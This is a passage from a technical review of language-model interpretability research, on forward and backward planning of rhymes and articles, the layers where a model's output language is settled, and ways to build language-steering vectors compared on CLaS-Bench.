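To test for backward planning, Maar and colleagues took the second lines that each model had written, deleted the first line and the final word, and had the model fill in that word again. Only the remaining words could then indicate the rhyme. Every model restored the original rhyme more often than chance. Models also restored the new rhyme in steered lines about as often as the original rhyme in unsteered lines, so steering had changed the earlier words in the line as well as the last one.

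In couplets by Qwen-3 models, Hanna and Ameisen found little backward planning, which means choosing the earlier words of a line to set up its rhyme. They used transcoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite the output of an MLP as a sum of a few directions called features. At the end of the first line, they suppressed the features for the original rhyme and amplified those for another. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models then produced the new rhyme in about 40 percent of cases, which is evidence that they plan the rhyme in advance (forward planning). Without steering, the larger model rhymes correctly about 60 percent of the time. To test for backward planning, they gave the steered model either its original second line or the one it had written under steering, with the last word removed. The model was equally likely to finish both with the new rhyme, so the steered wording had not prepared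 for that rhyme any better.

The two tests gave the model different context. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line and the steering in place, so the model had a strong source for the rhyme regardless of the second line's wording. Maar and colleagues removed that source, which makes small effects of wording easier to detect. Short-range planning would fit both results. Hanna and Ameisen found some features that seemed to prepare phrases such as "in the night" a few words ahead. In Gemma 2 9B, two attention heads that carry the rhyme information mostly affected the output towards the end of the line.

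The choice between "a" and "an" tests planning over a shorter distance. Maar and colleagues paired nouns such as "elephant" and "whale" and, at the end of questions that suggested one noun, steered the models toward the other. In all 23 models, steering shifted the article toward the form that suited the new noun. The noun changed less reliably, and on strongly suggestive questions the new noun appeared at only a fraction of its normal frequency. The vectors may have carried some information about the article directly, because they came from questions whose answers differed in article as well as noun.

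In a harder test, Hanna and Ameisen checked whether unsteered models chose the right article. Models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters always chose "a". Accuracy on "an" rose with size and passed 80 percent only at 14 billion parameters. When a model failed, multiplying the features for the planned noun by five made "an" much more likely, even at 4 and 8 billion parameters. These features were seldom active in the smallest models. In a similar task that required subtraction, small models wrote "there are 1 dog", so they got the number right but did not use it to choose the verb.

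### Why the results on small models differ

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as success. Maar and colleagues counted a shift in the expected direction as success, which a model can show even if it usually gets the article wrong. Hanna and Ameisen required correct answers, so a model that always writes "a" fails their test no matter how its hidden state responds to steering.

Hanna and Ameisen tested articles, verbs and couplets only on Qwen-3 models, and Ma and Rui's figures suggest that small Qwen models are unusually weak at couplets. Patching the last word redirected the rhyme in 15 percent of cases in Qwen3 1.7B, compared with 59 percent in the smaller Llama 3.2 1B. A model that rarely rhymes will score low wherever the researcher intervenes, so some of the apparent growth in planning may be growth in rhyming ability.

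The studies agree on which position matters. Editing the last word of a line affects the rhyme in many models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, but editing the newline has almost no effect in any of them. This suggests that in small models, the state at one token can influence a word about eight tokens later, but the models mostly get the rhyme directly from the word that determines it, not from a separate plan stored at the newline.

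### A rhyme comes once, a language in every word

A rhyme occurs at a single point, and the text before it may give little sign of it. The output language shows in almost every word, so the model can stay in that language by following the text already written, without a stored plan, as in the earlier "Le" example.

This difference may explain why an edit at the last prompt token can fail to change the rhyme but succeed in changing the language. In the couplet prompts of Maar and colleagues, the last prompt token is the newline, and steering there changed the rhyme in few models. But when Qian and Scherrer replaced one layer's state at the last prompt token with one from a translation into English, 68 to 94 percent of outputs were in English, depending on the language pair. The last prompt token produces the first word of the output, which reveals the language but not the rhyme. A vector injected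 only at the prompt could therefore set the language of a whole answer by changing only its first few words.

Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, point out that whatever a token computes at one layer of a transformer can reach later tokens only at a higher layer. A state that each token updated and passed on would therefore climb at least one layer per step, so it could make at most 35 steps in the 36-layer language component of Qwen3-VL-8B, the model they mainly studied. This leaves two main ways for a property to last. It can stay at one place in the cache, where every later token can read it, or each token can calculate it afresh.

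Gandikota and colleagues found that when their vision-language model listed letters from a picture, it calculated its place in the list afresh from the letters already written. When they blocked the last comma's attention to the last letter, the model repeated that letter in 67.8 percent of cases. The two attention heads in Gemma 2 9B are closer to a stored plan, since they attend to the end of the first line from every token of the second.

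The evidence suggests that the model adds the language signal as it produces each word. Gandikota and colleagues asked a model about the shape of a coloured marker in English, German, French or Chinese. One set of attention heads retrieved the shape in a form that hardly depended on the language of the question. A separate set of 16 heads supplied the language, and patching their outputs changed the language of the answer in 95.3 percent of cases without changing the shape. Fixing these heads at their average values for English turned 96.5 percent of non-English answers about photographs into English. However, these heads may still get the language from a state stored at the prompt, so the result does not show where the signal originates.

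Ustaomeroglu et al. (2026), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, compressed hidden states into short codes and measured how much information the codes shared with the model's predictions. They found that predictions depended most on recent computations, though earlier parts of the text still contributed. They also found that how far ahead a model plans varies with the task. A signal that the model renews from recent text would fit this pattern, but they did not study the choice of output language.

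### Separating a stored plan from a renewed signal

An experiment can separate the two explanations by making the hidden state and the text disagree. Suppose a French vector at the last token of an English prompt leads a model to write 20 tokens of French. The researcher can then create two mixed cases and let the model write another 100 tokens in each:

| Vector at the prompt | First 20 tokens of the answer | If the stored state decides | If the text decides |
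|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | Replaced with English | The answer returns to French | The answer stays in English |
| Removed | Left in French | The answer returns to English | The answer stays in French |

In the second case, the researcher must recompute the whole cache without the vector, because the French tokens attended to the steered state when the model wrote them and their cached states may still carry its effect. Two further runs, one with the vector and French text and one with neither, would show how often the language changes anyway. Repeating the test after 1, 5 and 20 tokens would show how soon, if ever, the text alone is enough to keep the output in French.

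Maar and colleagues ran a small test of this kind on Gemma 3 27B. They gave the model a question about how many keys were left, to which the correct answer was 3. Steering at the question mark made the model write "is" in 93 percent of cases and "1" in 58 percent. When they typed "is" into the answer themselves and left out the vector, the model never wrote "1". The verb alone could not explain the change in the number, so the steered state must have had its own effect. This question was unusually favourable, since steering changed "3" to "1" in only 9 percent of cases across the test questions.

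The same method could test an unsteered model told to "Answer in French". After the first sentence, the researcher would block attention to the instruction and to any other prompt tokens that might have copied it. If the answer stayed in French, the text already written would be enough to maintain the language. A long English quotation in the middle of the answer would make the test harder, because the most recent text would then be in English.

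Register may depend more on a stored state than language does, because the words that mark it can be far apart. A Russian message might give several sentences of train times before it first addresses the reader and the model must choose between the familiar "сможешь" and the polite "сможете". If the earlier sentences are neutral in style, they do little to guide that choice. A vector added once at the prompt would have to influence it through the cache, much as with a rhyme. A model trained to follow a latent plan might keep using such a state, but the rhyme results give little reason to expect this of an ordinary small model. A steering method that sets the language of a whole answer from one token could therefore still fail to set its register.

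## The layers at which the output language is settled

The layer where researchers add a steering vector limits what the vector can change. If they add it too early, later layers may override it with information from the prompt, and if they add it too late, the first word may already be determined. To find the useful layers, researchers decode the hidden state at each layer to see which language it resembles, or copy hidden states between runs to see which language comes out.

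### Reading the language from the middle layers

The simplest decoding method is the logit lens. It takes the hidden state h from a middle layer and treats it as though it came from the last one:

p = softmax(U · norm(h))

Here norm is the rescaling the model applies after its final layer, and U is the unembedding matrix. The resulting probabilities roughly indicate the word the model would write if it stopped at that layer.

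Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, applied the lens to Llama-2, whose training text was about 90 percent English. They chose words that are a single token in both Chinese and English so they could read off both probabilities. When the prompt asked for the Chinese translation of the French word "fleur", the middle layers gave "flower" and the last layer gave "花". In translation tasks, both the Chinese and the English word had negligible probability in the first half of the layers. The English word's probability then rose sharply, and the Chinese word's overtook it towards the end.

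This looks as if the model translates into English first and then into Chinese. Wendler and colleagues prefer a weaker reading, in which the middle layers represent a language-neutral concept that lies closer to English words than to words in other languages. In *LinguaMap*, Tamo, Carlander-Reuterfelt and colleagues (2026) found this bias toward English in Qwen-3-32B but not in Bloom-7.1B. *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) reports no English signal in the middle layers of mGPT, a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on a balanced mix of languages.

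The lens can also exaggerate the English. In *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026) compared it with two other probes on the same hidden states. One was the tuned lens, which first passes the state through a learned map that predicts the final layer's state. The other compared the state with clusters of hidden states from text in each language. Both gave more weight to the languages of the task and less to English. The tuned lens may understate English, because training it to predict the final state can erase an English stage that did occur. Results can also depend on the text used to fit a lens. In *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026), lenses fitted on English and on Chinese text gave different results on 39 of 80 prompts for whether the same hidden state in a Qwen model pointed to Latin or Chinese script.

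A middle layer that decodes to English is therefore only a hint about the language of the output.

### Four donor states

Qian and Scherrer patched the base version of Gemma-3-4B, which has 34 layers. Their prompts contained five example translations, then a new sentence, then the name of the target language and a colon. They used xCOMET-XL, an automatic quality score, to find sentences that the model translated well in one direction but badly in another, such as well from English into Swedish but badly from English into Nynorsk. They then copied the hidden state at the final colon from the successful run into the failing one, at one layer at a time. In each run, they changed the state only once, before the model wrote the first word of its output.

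If the output improves, the copied state may have supplied the meaning of the sentence, the choice of language, or both. To tell these apart, they used four kinds of "donor" state:

| Donor | What goes into the failing run |
|---|---|
| Matched | The state from the successful translation of the same content |
| Shuffled | The state from the successful translation of a different sentence |
| Mean | The average state of all successful translations, rescaled to a normal length |
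| Mean difference | The failing run's own state, plus the average successful state minus the average failing state |

If the matched and shuffled donors have the same effect, that effect does not depend on the sentence's content. If only the matched donor helps, the state must carry information about that sentence. The mean donor is not specific to any sentence, so it tests whether a general signal is enough. The mean difference keeps the failing run's own state and shifts it in one direction. It is the difference-in-means steering vector, added at the last prompt token with α = 1, so it directly tests a plan vector.

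The 22 pairs of translation directions provide another control. In seven of them, both runs had the same target language, so the patch could not change the language and any improvement had to come from content. In the other 15, the target languages differed.

### English first, then content, then other languages

In six pairs, the donor came from a translation into English and the failing run was meant to produce another language. Patching before layer 15 did almost nothing. Qian and Scherrer measured the effect with chrF++, which scores the overlap of characters and words with a reference translation from 0 to 100. At layer 16, similarity to the English reference rose by 28.5 points with the matched donor, 28.5 with the shuffled one, 31.8 with the mean and 29.4 with the mean difference. At this layer, it evidently made no difference which sentence the donor came from, and adding one fixed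 vector worked as well as replacing the whole state. Most outputs switched to English even though the prompt still contained five examples in the other language.

The content was settled one layer later than the language. In the pairs with the same target language, the matched donor at layer 17 raised the score by 1.8 points, while the shuffled donor lowered it by 2.4. The step was clearer in a multiple-choice reading test, which used questions that the model got wrong in one language and right in another. When the matched state was patched in, the model answered 22 percent of the questions correctly at layer 16 and 71 percent at layer 17. With the shuffled donor, accuracy levelled off at 26 percent, about chance.

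Switches to languages other than English were much rarer than switches to English and mostly began at layers 22 to 24. The table gives the highest share of outputs that switched with the matched donor.

| Language the prompt asked for | Donor's target language | Outputs switched |
|---|---|---|
| Several | English | 68–94% |
| Khmer | Chinese | 44% |
| Khmer | Hindi | 42% |
| Nynorsk | Swedish | 12% |
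| Ukrainian | Russian | 8% |

The one pair with a German donor behaved like the English pairs, so the early signal may favour well-resourced Latin-script languages in general. Kashmiri was another exception. The model translates into it so poorly that all four donors overrode it at layer 17.

The logit lens gave similar results on the same prompts. When the model translated from English into Nynorsk, the probability of English function words rose after layer 16, peaked at 47 percent at layer 22, and fell to 3 percent by the last layer. When it translated into Russian, the probability of Cyrillic tokens was at most 10 percent up to layer 23, then rose to 38 percent at layer 24 and 97 percent at the last layer.

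The early signal that Qian and Scherrer call an English default must already differ at layer 16 according to whether the output should be in English. If it were the same for a translation into Chinese and a translation into English, swapping their states at that layer would not change the output language. One explanation is that layer 16 only separates English from other languages, and the identity of the other language reaches the last token later. Qian and Scherrer did not test this, but a result from *Separating Syntax from Language* suggests something similar. When Llama 3 8B translated "the red apple" from German into French, its middle layers favoured the English word "apple" over "red". French puts the noun first, so the state already reflected French word order while the decoded word was still English.

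The evidence for layer 24 is much weaker than for layer 16. The peak switch rates for the closely related languages are about 18 of 148 Nynorsk sentences and 12 of 151 Ukrainian ones, and up to 3 percent of outputs counted as switched without any patch. The lens results make the late stage more credible, but the patching results alone would not establish it.

### Replication in Qwen and Llama

Qian and Scherrer repeated the experiments on two larger base models and found the same order.

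| | Gemma-3-4B | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of layers | 34 | 32 | 32 |
| Switch to English | 16 | 18 | 13 |
| Content transfers | 17 | 19 | 14 |
| Other target languages | 24 | 28 | 24 |
| Reading test, matched donor, last layer | 87% | 99% | 98% |
| Reading test, shuffled donor, last layer | 27% | 25% | 23% |

The English switch came between 41 and 56 percent of the way through the network, so the layer number in one model does not reliably predict the layer number in another. The transition was more gradual in Llama, where the effect built up over layers 10 to 13. At layer 13, the matched donor already beat the shuffled one by 0.74 points. This is under 2 percent of the total effect, but it means language and content overlap slightly in this model.

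The layers for other target languages come from only two language pairs, Nynorsk with Swedish and Ukrainian with Russian. For Llama, these pairs had just 46 and 45 sentences.

In Llama-3.1, a new language can take effect in patching at an earlier layer than the one where it appears in the logit lens. *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis* (2025) finds that the model's decoded output switches to the target language in the last three layers, well after layer 24. Someone who uses only the logit lens to choose a layer for a steering vector might therefore inject it too late.

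### Why other studies find language before content

Previous patching work found that the target language is settled at an earlier layer than the content. In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) copied the last token's state from a prompt translating "book" into Italian into a prompt translating "lemon" into Chinese. When they patched Llama-2-7B before layer 12, it still wrote the Chinese word for lemon. From layer 12 it wrote "limone", the Italian for lemon, and from about layer 16 it wrote "libro", the Italian for book.

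*Separating Syntax from Language* adds word order as a separate step. In one experiment, the original prompt called for "green car" in French and the donor prompt for "red chair" in Dutch. Unpatched, Llama 3 8B continued with the French noun "voiture" (car). Patching at layer 14 produced the French adjective "verte" (green), because Dutch puts the adjective before the noun. Patching at layer 17 produced the Dutch "groene" (green), and at layer 19 "rode" (red). Word order changed at the earliest layer, followed by language and then content, in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset.

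These results are consistent with Qian and Scherrer's first two stages if Italian, like German, counts as part of the early Latin-script signal. The studies differ on when other languages are settled, but much of that difference could come from how each measured a switch. Dumas and colleagues and *Separating Syntax from Language* measure only the next token. Qian and Scherrer identify the language of a whole translated sentence, and each new token in that sentence can attend to the language name and examples in the prompt. A patch might change the first word to Russian but leave the sentence as a whole in Ukrainian. The averages in *Separating Syntax from Language* also include English as a target language, which would shift the measured language switch towards earlier layers. Scoring the first word and the whole sentence in the same runs would show how much of the disagreement remains when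 the studies' results are measured the same way.

Whether content or output language is settled first also depends on whether "content" means the relation being looked up or the answer. In *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) studied factual prompts such as "The capital of France is" in the multilingual models XGLM and EuroLLM. They found that the last token first represented the relation (here, "capital of"), then the output language, and then the answer.

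Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026), in *Translation Heads*, patched single attention heads in the same Gemma base model that Qian and Scherrer used. For translation from English into French, the two heads with the most influence on the target language were in layers 17 and 24. This fits a process with an early and a late language step, although two heads from one language pair are weak evidence. In a larger Gemma model, disabling such heads disrupted the output language except when the target was English.

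### A single direction that features do not reproduce

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

ĥ = Σ a_f d_f + b

where d_f is the direction of feature f, a_f is how active the feature is, b is a constant, and ĥ approximates the original state. If a handful of English features carried the language switch, a researcher could build a cleaner steering vector from them.

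Qian and Scherrer first tested how well features could reproduce r, the mean-difference vector. With r̂ as the best combination of the 50 top-ranked features, the share they explain is

R² = 1 − ‖r − r̂‖² / ‖r‖²

For the English pairs, R² averaged 0.80 at layer 13, 0.48 at layer 15, 0.54 at layer 16 and 0.76 at layer 17. The features described the vector worst at the layers where patching began to switch the language. Using 100 features raised R² at layer 15 only to 0.54.

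They then edited the features directly. At each layer, they picked three to seven features and checked by hand that these responded to the right language. They removed the features of the failing run's language, added the English ones, or did both. Between 0 and 5 percent of outputs were in English, the same as with no intervention. With the matched, mean and mean-difference donors, 76 to 97 percent were in English in the same comparison. Making the feature edits four times as strong did not help.

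Closely related languages gave the opposite result. At layers 24 and 25, 50 features explained 91 to 95 percent of the difference between Nynorsk and Swedish or between Ukrainian and Russian, yet editing them did not change the output language. This is only weak evidence against the features, because even the full matched state switched just 6 or 7 percent of outputs at layer 24, which left the features almost no effect to reproduce. An English donor switched 76 percent of outputs at that layer, so it was not too late for every language switch. The last prompt token seems to be the wrong place, or at least not the only place, to change one of these languages into the other.

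In a third test, Qian and Scherrer removed the features specific to each sentence from the donor states and kept those shared by at least 90 percent of them. At layer 16, the filtered state worked 4.6 points better than the original. From layer 17 onwards it worked worse, because it lacked content the model would have used. Averaging over many sentences should therefore do no harm to a vector injected at layer 16, since it mostly removes detail that does not help there.

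The feature results don't carry over well to the other models. The SAEs for Gemma reproduced its hidden states with 90 to 96 percent fidelity, compared with 45 to 73 percent for Qwen and 26 to 55 percent for Llama. Feature edits also failed to switch Qwen to English, possibly because its SAEs were poor. The test was not possible on Llama. Even in Gemma, the result applies only to these SAEs and this way of choosing features. Other researchers, including Chou and colleagues, have switched a model's language with SAE features.

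### What this means for a vector at one position

In a 4-billion-parameter model, adding a fixed vector once, at one token and one layer, switched most translations to English. The same vector worked across sentences, so it didn't have to be recomputed for each prompt. The outputs ended at the first line break, so the experiments show that the switch can last for a sentence or so, but they don't test whether it lasts for several paragraphs.

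Most users of steering would want to go the other way, from an English prompt to an answer in another language. The evidence for this is poor, apart from the single German pair. The low rates may understate what a vector can do in ordinary use, because in these experiments it had to overcome a named target language and five examples, whereas a plain English question doesn't specify the language of the answer.

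Adding a vector is also safer than replacing the state. From layer 17 onward in Gemma, the last token's state contains information about the particular sentence, and replacing the state deletes it. This is why the shuffled donor lowered translation quality at this layer.

If steering one position is not enough, the vector can be applied at more positions. *ReCoVeR the Target Language* (2025) steers every token at every layer of Qwen2.5. Leaving out one layer at a time hurt results most in layers 1 and 2 and in layers 22 to 27. Early layers had no effect in the patching results, but patching changed only the last token, so later layers could still read the original language from the rest of the prompt. Steering every token removes that source. Changing only late layers can also be enough when the change applies throughout the text. Tamo and colleagues retrained only the final layers of Qwen-3-32B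 and Bloom-7.1B, 3 to 5 percent of the parameters, and over 98 percent of answers were in the intended language.

Changing a single position might still work if the right word is put in at the right moment. Nie, Schmid and Schütze (2025), in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models*, studied answers in which Llama3-8B switched out of the prompt's language. They replaced the first token in the wrong language with one from a version of the model tuned on many languages. Across 15 languages, the share of answers with every line in the right language rose from 36.5 to 68.9 percent. One token can redirect much of the text after it, at least when the prompt is in the same language as the token. Nynorsk and Swedish share many words, so the first word may do little to distinguish them. This could be one reason why the Swedish donor so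 rarely worked.

Qian and Scherrer warn against reading a failed patch as proof that a signal is absent. They changed one position and one layer at a time, so they would miss a signal that other tokens carry or that several layers share. They tested only three base models, and they expect the order of the stages to generalise better than the layer numbers. A vector for an instruction-tuned model, whose prompts usually end in a formatting marker, needs its own search for the right layer.

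## Extracting a vector from the model's activations

Qian and Scherrer made their steering vector by subtracting one average hidden state from another. Researchers have several other ways to turn recorded hidden states into a direction, and the choice greatly affects the results. On one benchmark, methods applied to the same 8-billion-parameter model scored from 15 to 85 out of 100.

### Recording the hidden states

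To make a language vector, a researcher collects sentences in the source and target languages, runs them through the model, and records the hidden states at one layer. The researcher then computes a direction from those states and sets its length.

Parallel sentences, which are translations of each other, are the safest material because their content matches. *LangFIR* (Wong, Sajjad and Siddique, 2026) used 100 pairs per language, Chou and colleagues used 1,000, and Srivastav used 20,000. The main method in *CLaS-Bench* instead averaged over 10 million tokens of web text per language, which balances the topics only roughly.

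The researcher can average the hidden states of all tokens in a sentence or keep only the last token's. When Chou and colleagues compared both options for choosing SAE features, the last token gave better results at every layer. For a plan vector, it makes sense to record the states at the position where the vector will be inserted, as Qian and Scherrer did with the colon at the end of their prompts.

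Most methods then divide the direction by its length, so that α alone sets how far the hidden state moves. Srivastav instead uses the average distance between the two languages along the direction as the unit, so α = 1 moves a typical English state to the position of a typical Spanish or Chinese one along that direction. With difference-in-means vectors of length 1, Wong and colleagues settled on an α of 10 in Llama-3.1-8B and 10,000 in Gemma 3 4B, presumably because Gemma's hidden states are much longer.

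### Difference in means

The simplest direction is the average target state minus the average source state:

v = h̄(target) − h̄(source)

*Steering large language models* (Wendler, 2024) gives a short derivation of why subtracting the average hidden state over English sentences from the average over Spanish sentences should isolate the language. Suppose that each hidden state is the sum of a part for the language and a part for everything else. The Spanish average is then z(Spanish) + r̄, where r̄ is the average of everything else, and the English average is z(English) + r̄. The difference is z(Spanish) − z(English). r̄ can be large, but it cancels only if it is the same in both sets.

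In an example with three sentences in two languages, each hidden state has only two numbers. The first depends on the content and the second on the language.

| | Sentence A | Sentence B | Sentence C |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | (−3, 0) | (0, 0) | (3, 0) |
| Spanish | (−3, 4) | (0, 4) | (3, 4) |

The English average is (0, 0) and the Spanish average is (0, 4), so the difference is (0, 4). Adding it to the English state of sentence C gives (3, 4), which is the Spanish state of the same sentence.

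The method isolates language less well when the content of the two sets doesn't match. If the English set had only sentences A and B, and the Spanish set only B and C, the averages would be (−1.5, 0) and (1.5, 4). Adding their difference, (3, 4), would change the content along with the language.

### Principal components

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which a set of hidden states varies most. The researcher subtracts the overall average μ from each of the N states and computes the covariance matrix

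C = (1/N) Σ (hᵢ − μ)(hᵢ − μ)ᵀ

The components are the directions u that satisfy Cu = λu, where λ is the variance along u. The first component has the largest variance. PCA uses no labels, so it does not favour language over any other source of variation.

The average of the six states in the example is (0, 2). Their variance is 6 along the content direction and 4 along the language direction. The first component is therefore (1, 0), the content direction, and only the second, (0, 1), separates English from Spanish. Steering with the first component would change the content but not the language.

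Srivastav deals with this by using the labels afterwards. He pools the states of both languages, keeps the first 150 components, and chooses the one with the largest absolute value of Cohen's d:

d = (m(target) − m(source)) / s

Here m is a language's average position along the component, and s is the spread within the languages. In the example, d is zero for the content component. The language component has a gap of 4 and no spread, so it clearly ranks first.

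*CLaS-Bench* applies PCA to the target language alone and keeps 20 components as the rows of a matrix U. During generation, it projects the current hidden state onto those components and adds the result:

u = UᵀUh

h′ = h + αu / ‖u‖

In the example, all three Spanish states have the same language coordinate, so subtracting their average, (0, 4), removes it. The only component left is (1, 0). An English state of (3, 0) then gives u = (3, 0), and with α = 4 the steered state is (7, 0). Steering has made the content more extreme without changing the language.

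### Probes and discriminants

For a single language, a linear probe needs only one list of weights, w, and one constant, b:

p = σ(w·h + b)

The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, so p can be read as the probability that the state comes from that language. The steering vector is w divided by its length. *CLaS-Bench* trained each probe on 100,000 states from the target language and another 100,000 from other languages.

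Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) computes its direction straight from a formula, with no gradual training:

v = Σ_w⁻¹ (μ(target) − μ(other))

The bracket is the difference in means, and Σ_w is the covariance within each group, which describes how the states of one language vary. If they vary equally in every direction, LDA gives the same direction as the difference in means. Otherwise, LDA gives less weight to directions in which states of the same language vary widely, because these are less useful for telling languages apart.

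### Language-specific neurons

A neuron here is one unit inside an MLP. Some neurons are active mostly on text in one language, and the method LAPE (language activation probability entropy) looks for them. For each neuron, the researcher measures the share of tokens in language l on which it is active, pₗ, and divides by the sum over all languages to get qₗ. The entropy is

H = −Σ qₗ log qₗ

A neuron active in only one language has an entropy of 0, while one equally active in all 32 of the benchmark's languages has an entropy of log 32, or about 3.47. The researcher keeps the neurons with the lowest entropy.

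To steer, the researcher adds α times each selected neuron's average activity in the target language to its current activity, or replaces the current activity with that amount. The researcher can also set the neurons of other languages to zero. This method edits many neurons, often in several layers, rather than adding a single vector. In *CLaS-Bench*, activating the target language's neurons and switching off those of other languages worked better than activation alone. Raising the share of selected neurons from 1 to 5 percent helped slightly.

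### Features from a sparse autoencoder

The SAE described in the previous section gives each feature j an activity aⱼ and a direction dⱼ. Chou and colleagues compare a feature's average activity in the target language and in English:

Δⱼ = āⱼ(target) − āⱼ(English)

They then add a single feature to the hidden state, with this difference as its strength:

h′ = h + Δⱼdⱼ

At each layer, they tested the three features with the largest differences and reported the best one.

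A feature that separates Spanish from English may also be active in French. *Improving SAE-based Language Steering with Prompting in Large Language Models* (Zwirner, Hu and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares each feature's activity in the target language with its average activity in five other languages. It also reports the best of the top three features.

Wong and colleagues need text in only one language. They run 100 target-language sentences through the model, along with 100 sequences of random tokens. For each feature, they calculate

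ρⱼ = samples in which feature j is active / all samples

They keep the features for which ρⱼ reaches a threshold of 0.8 to 1 on the real sentences, and discard any that also reach it on the random tokens. Features that respond to punctuation or spacing are usually active on random tokens too, so the filter removes them. In Llama-3.1-8B, it removed nearly all the candidates and typically left fewer than five per language. The steering vector is the sum of the remaining features, weighted by their average activity:

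v = Σ āⱼdⱼ

Ten sentences worked about as well as 100, but leaving out the filter cut the share of outputs in the target language by a factor of about 18. The average activity on Spanish text mostly reflects what all texts have in common. Difference in means removes this shared part by subtracting the average activity on English text, and here the random tokens replace the English text.

The SAE method in *CLaS-Bench* makes no selection. It computes Δⱼ for every feature and adds all of them at once.

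### Results on CLaS-Bench

*CLaS-Bench* tested these kinds of methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with its 70 questions in 32 languages. The table gives the share of answers in the target language, their relevance, and the steering score that combines the two, all out of 100.

| Method | In target language | Relevance | Steering score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 83.5 | 85.5 | 84.5 |
| Language-specific neurons | 80.2 | 80.0 | 80.1 |
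| Request in English | 54.8 | 88.5 | 67.7 |
| Request in the target language | 53.5 | 90.4 | 67.3 |
| Linear probe | 34.0 | 85.2 | 48.6 |
| SAE, all features | 29.5 | 74.3 | 42.3 |
| LDA | 13.9 | 79.3 | 23.6 |
| PCA, target language only | 48.6 | 8.9 | 15.1 |

The overall scores are harmonic means of the two averages, so they differ a little from the average of the 32 individual scores. That average is 81.9 for difference in means, 77.9 for neurons and 63.7 for requests in English, the same order as in the overall scores. Difference in means and neurons used 10 million tokens per language, PCA used 500,000 and LDA used 100,000.

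Difference in means scored above 90 in 19 languages but only 8.5 in Tibetan, 15.6 in Maltese and 32.9 in Georgian. It also scored below 50 in Kazakh and Swahili. When the target language was Tibetan, 4.5 percent of answers were in Tibetan, hardly more than the 3.1 percent expected without steering.

These languages have less training text than most of the others, but that can't be the whole explanation. When the prompt asked in English for an answer in the target language, 91.9 percent of answers were in Georgian and 94.8 percent in Maltese, although many of the Maltese answers were poor. The model can evidently write in both languages, but the vector fails to make it do so. This may be because every language was steered at the same layer (20) and strength (α = 5), which may suit most languages but not these few. Aya-Expanse-8B, the benchmark's other model, showed the same gap, answering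 in Georgian 98.2 percent of the time when asked to and 19.1 percent of the time with the vector.

Prompting scored only 7.1 for English because it usually failed to switch the language. The answers were good, with a relevance of 92.6, but only 3.7 percent of them were in English. Llama's published sample answers show the same failure. In one, a Russian question with the instruction "Respond in English" received an answer in Russian. The two prompting baselines have identical rates because their instructions for English are the same.

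It would be strange if Llama were least willing to use English on request, since the same kind of instruction produced Swahili in 95.8 percent of answers. The wording was clear enough for Aya, which answered in English 89.1 percent of the time. Nie and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B almost always used the right language in Marchisio and colleagues' benchmark. A strong habit of answering in the user's language could explain some of the failures, but not why English did so much worse than Swahili. An error in the experiment, such as leaving out the instruction when the target was English, would produce almost the same score. Only a new run could settle this, and until then the English result is poor evidence against prompting. Leaving English out makes little difference to the overall comparison, since it raises the average prompting score only from 63.7 to 65.5.

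The choice of model matters more. On Aya, requests in English scored 90.2, the neuron method 84.2 and difference in means 83.1, while the probe, LDA and PCA all scored 15 or less. Difference in means is therefore a good default among the vector methods, but the benchmark does not show that it generally works better than asking the model.

### Why PCA fails in one study and works in another

PCA came last in *CLaS-Bench*, yet Srivastav used it to switch the output language of two smaller models. *CLaS-Bench* uses PCA to find the main variation within one language, whereas Srivastav uses it to find the component that best separates two languages. Srivastav chooses that component using language labels, so in practice the method is closer to difference in means than to ordinary PCA. It can still miss part of the difference between two languages, because it keeps only one component and the difference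 may be spread over several.

Based on the example with six states, PCA on one language should not change the output language. This held in Aya, where 3.7 percent of answers were in the target language and relevance stayed at 94.3. Wong and colleagues also fitted PCA to the target language alone, and 4 to 10 percent of their outputs were in that language, depending on the model, compared with 2 to 6 percent without steering.

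Llama's benchmark result is different. The classifier labelled 48.6 percent of its answers as being in the target language, but nearly all of them were useless. The benchmark applied the vector at layer 4 with a strength of 5, and its other experiments show that strong steering in early layers severely damages the text. Some of the answers labelled as the target language may therefore be gibberish. Some of the switching was real, though, since a Spanish question about stress got a mostly German answer that broke off at "1. 2023." German web text also contains English words and foreign names, so the states may vary along a language direction even within the German set, and the three identical language coordinates in the example are a simplification.

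### Why SAE features work in some studies and not others

The results for SAE features differ even more. The table gives the share of outputs in the target language, with ranges across languages for the single-feature methods and averages for the rest.

| Study | Model | Features added | In target language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chou and colleagues | Gemma-2-9B | One | 85–98% |
| Zwirner and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | One | 74–99% |
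| Wong and colleagues | Gemma 3 4B | Filtered | 72% |
| Wong and colleagues | Gemma 3 4B | All | 81% |
| Wong and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Filtered | 68% |
| Wong and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | All | 11% |
| *CLaS-Bench* | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | All | 30% |

Adding all the features works well in Gemma and badly in Llama. The mathematics suggests why. An SAE turns features back into a hidden state by a simple weighted sum, so adding up the average differences of all features gives

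Σ Δⱼdⱼ = v − (ē(target) − ē(source))

where v is the ordinary difference in means and ē is the average error that the SAE makes when it reproduces a language's hidden states. With a perfect SAE, the errors would be zero and the two methods would give the same vector. In Gemma 3 4B they were nearly equal, at 81.2 percent for the SAE version and 85.3 percent for difference in means. In Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 11.2 and 74.2 percent. Qian and Scherrer found that the SAEs they used for Llama reproduced its hidden states much less accurately than those for Gemma, which fits this explanation. *CLaS-Bench* also names reconstruction error as a possible cause of its low score.

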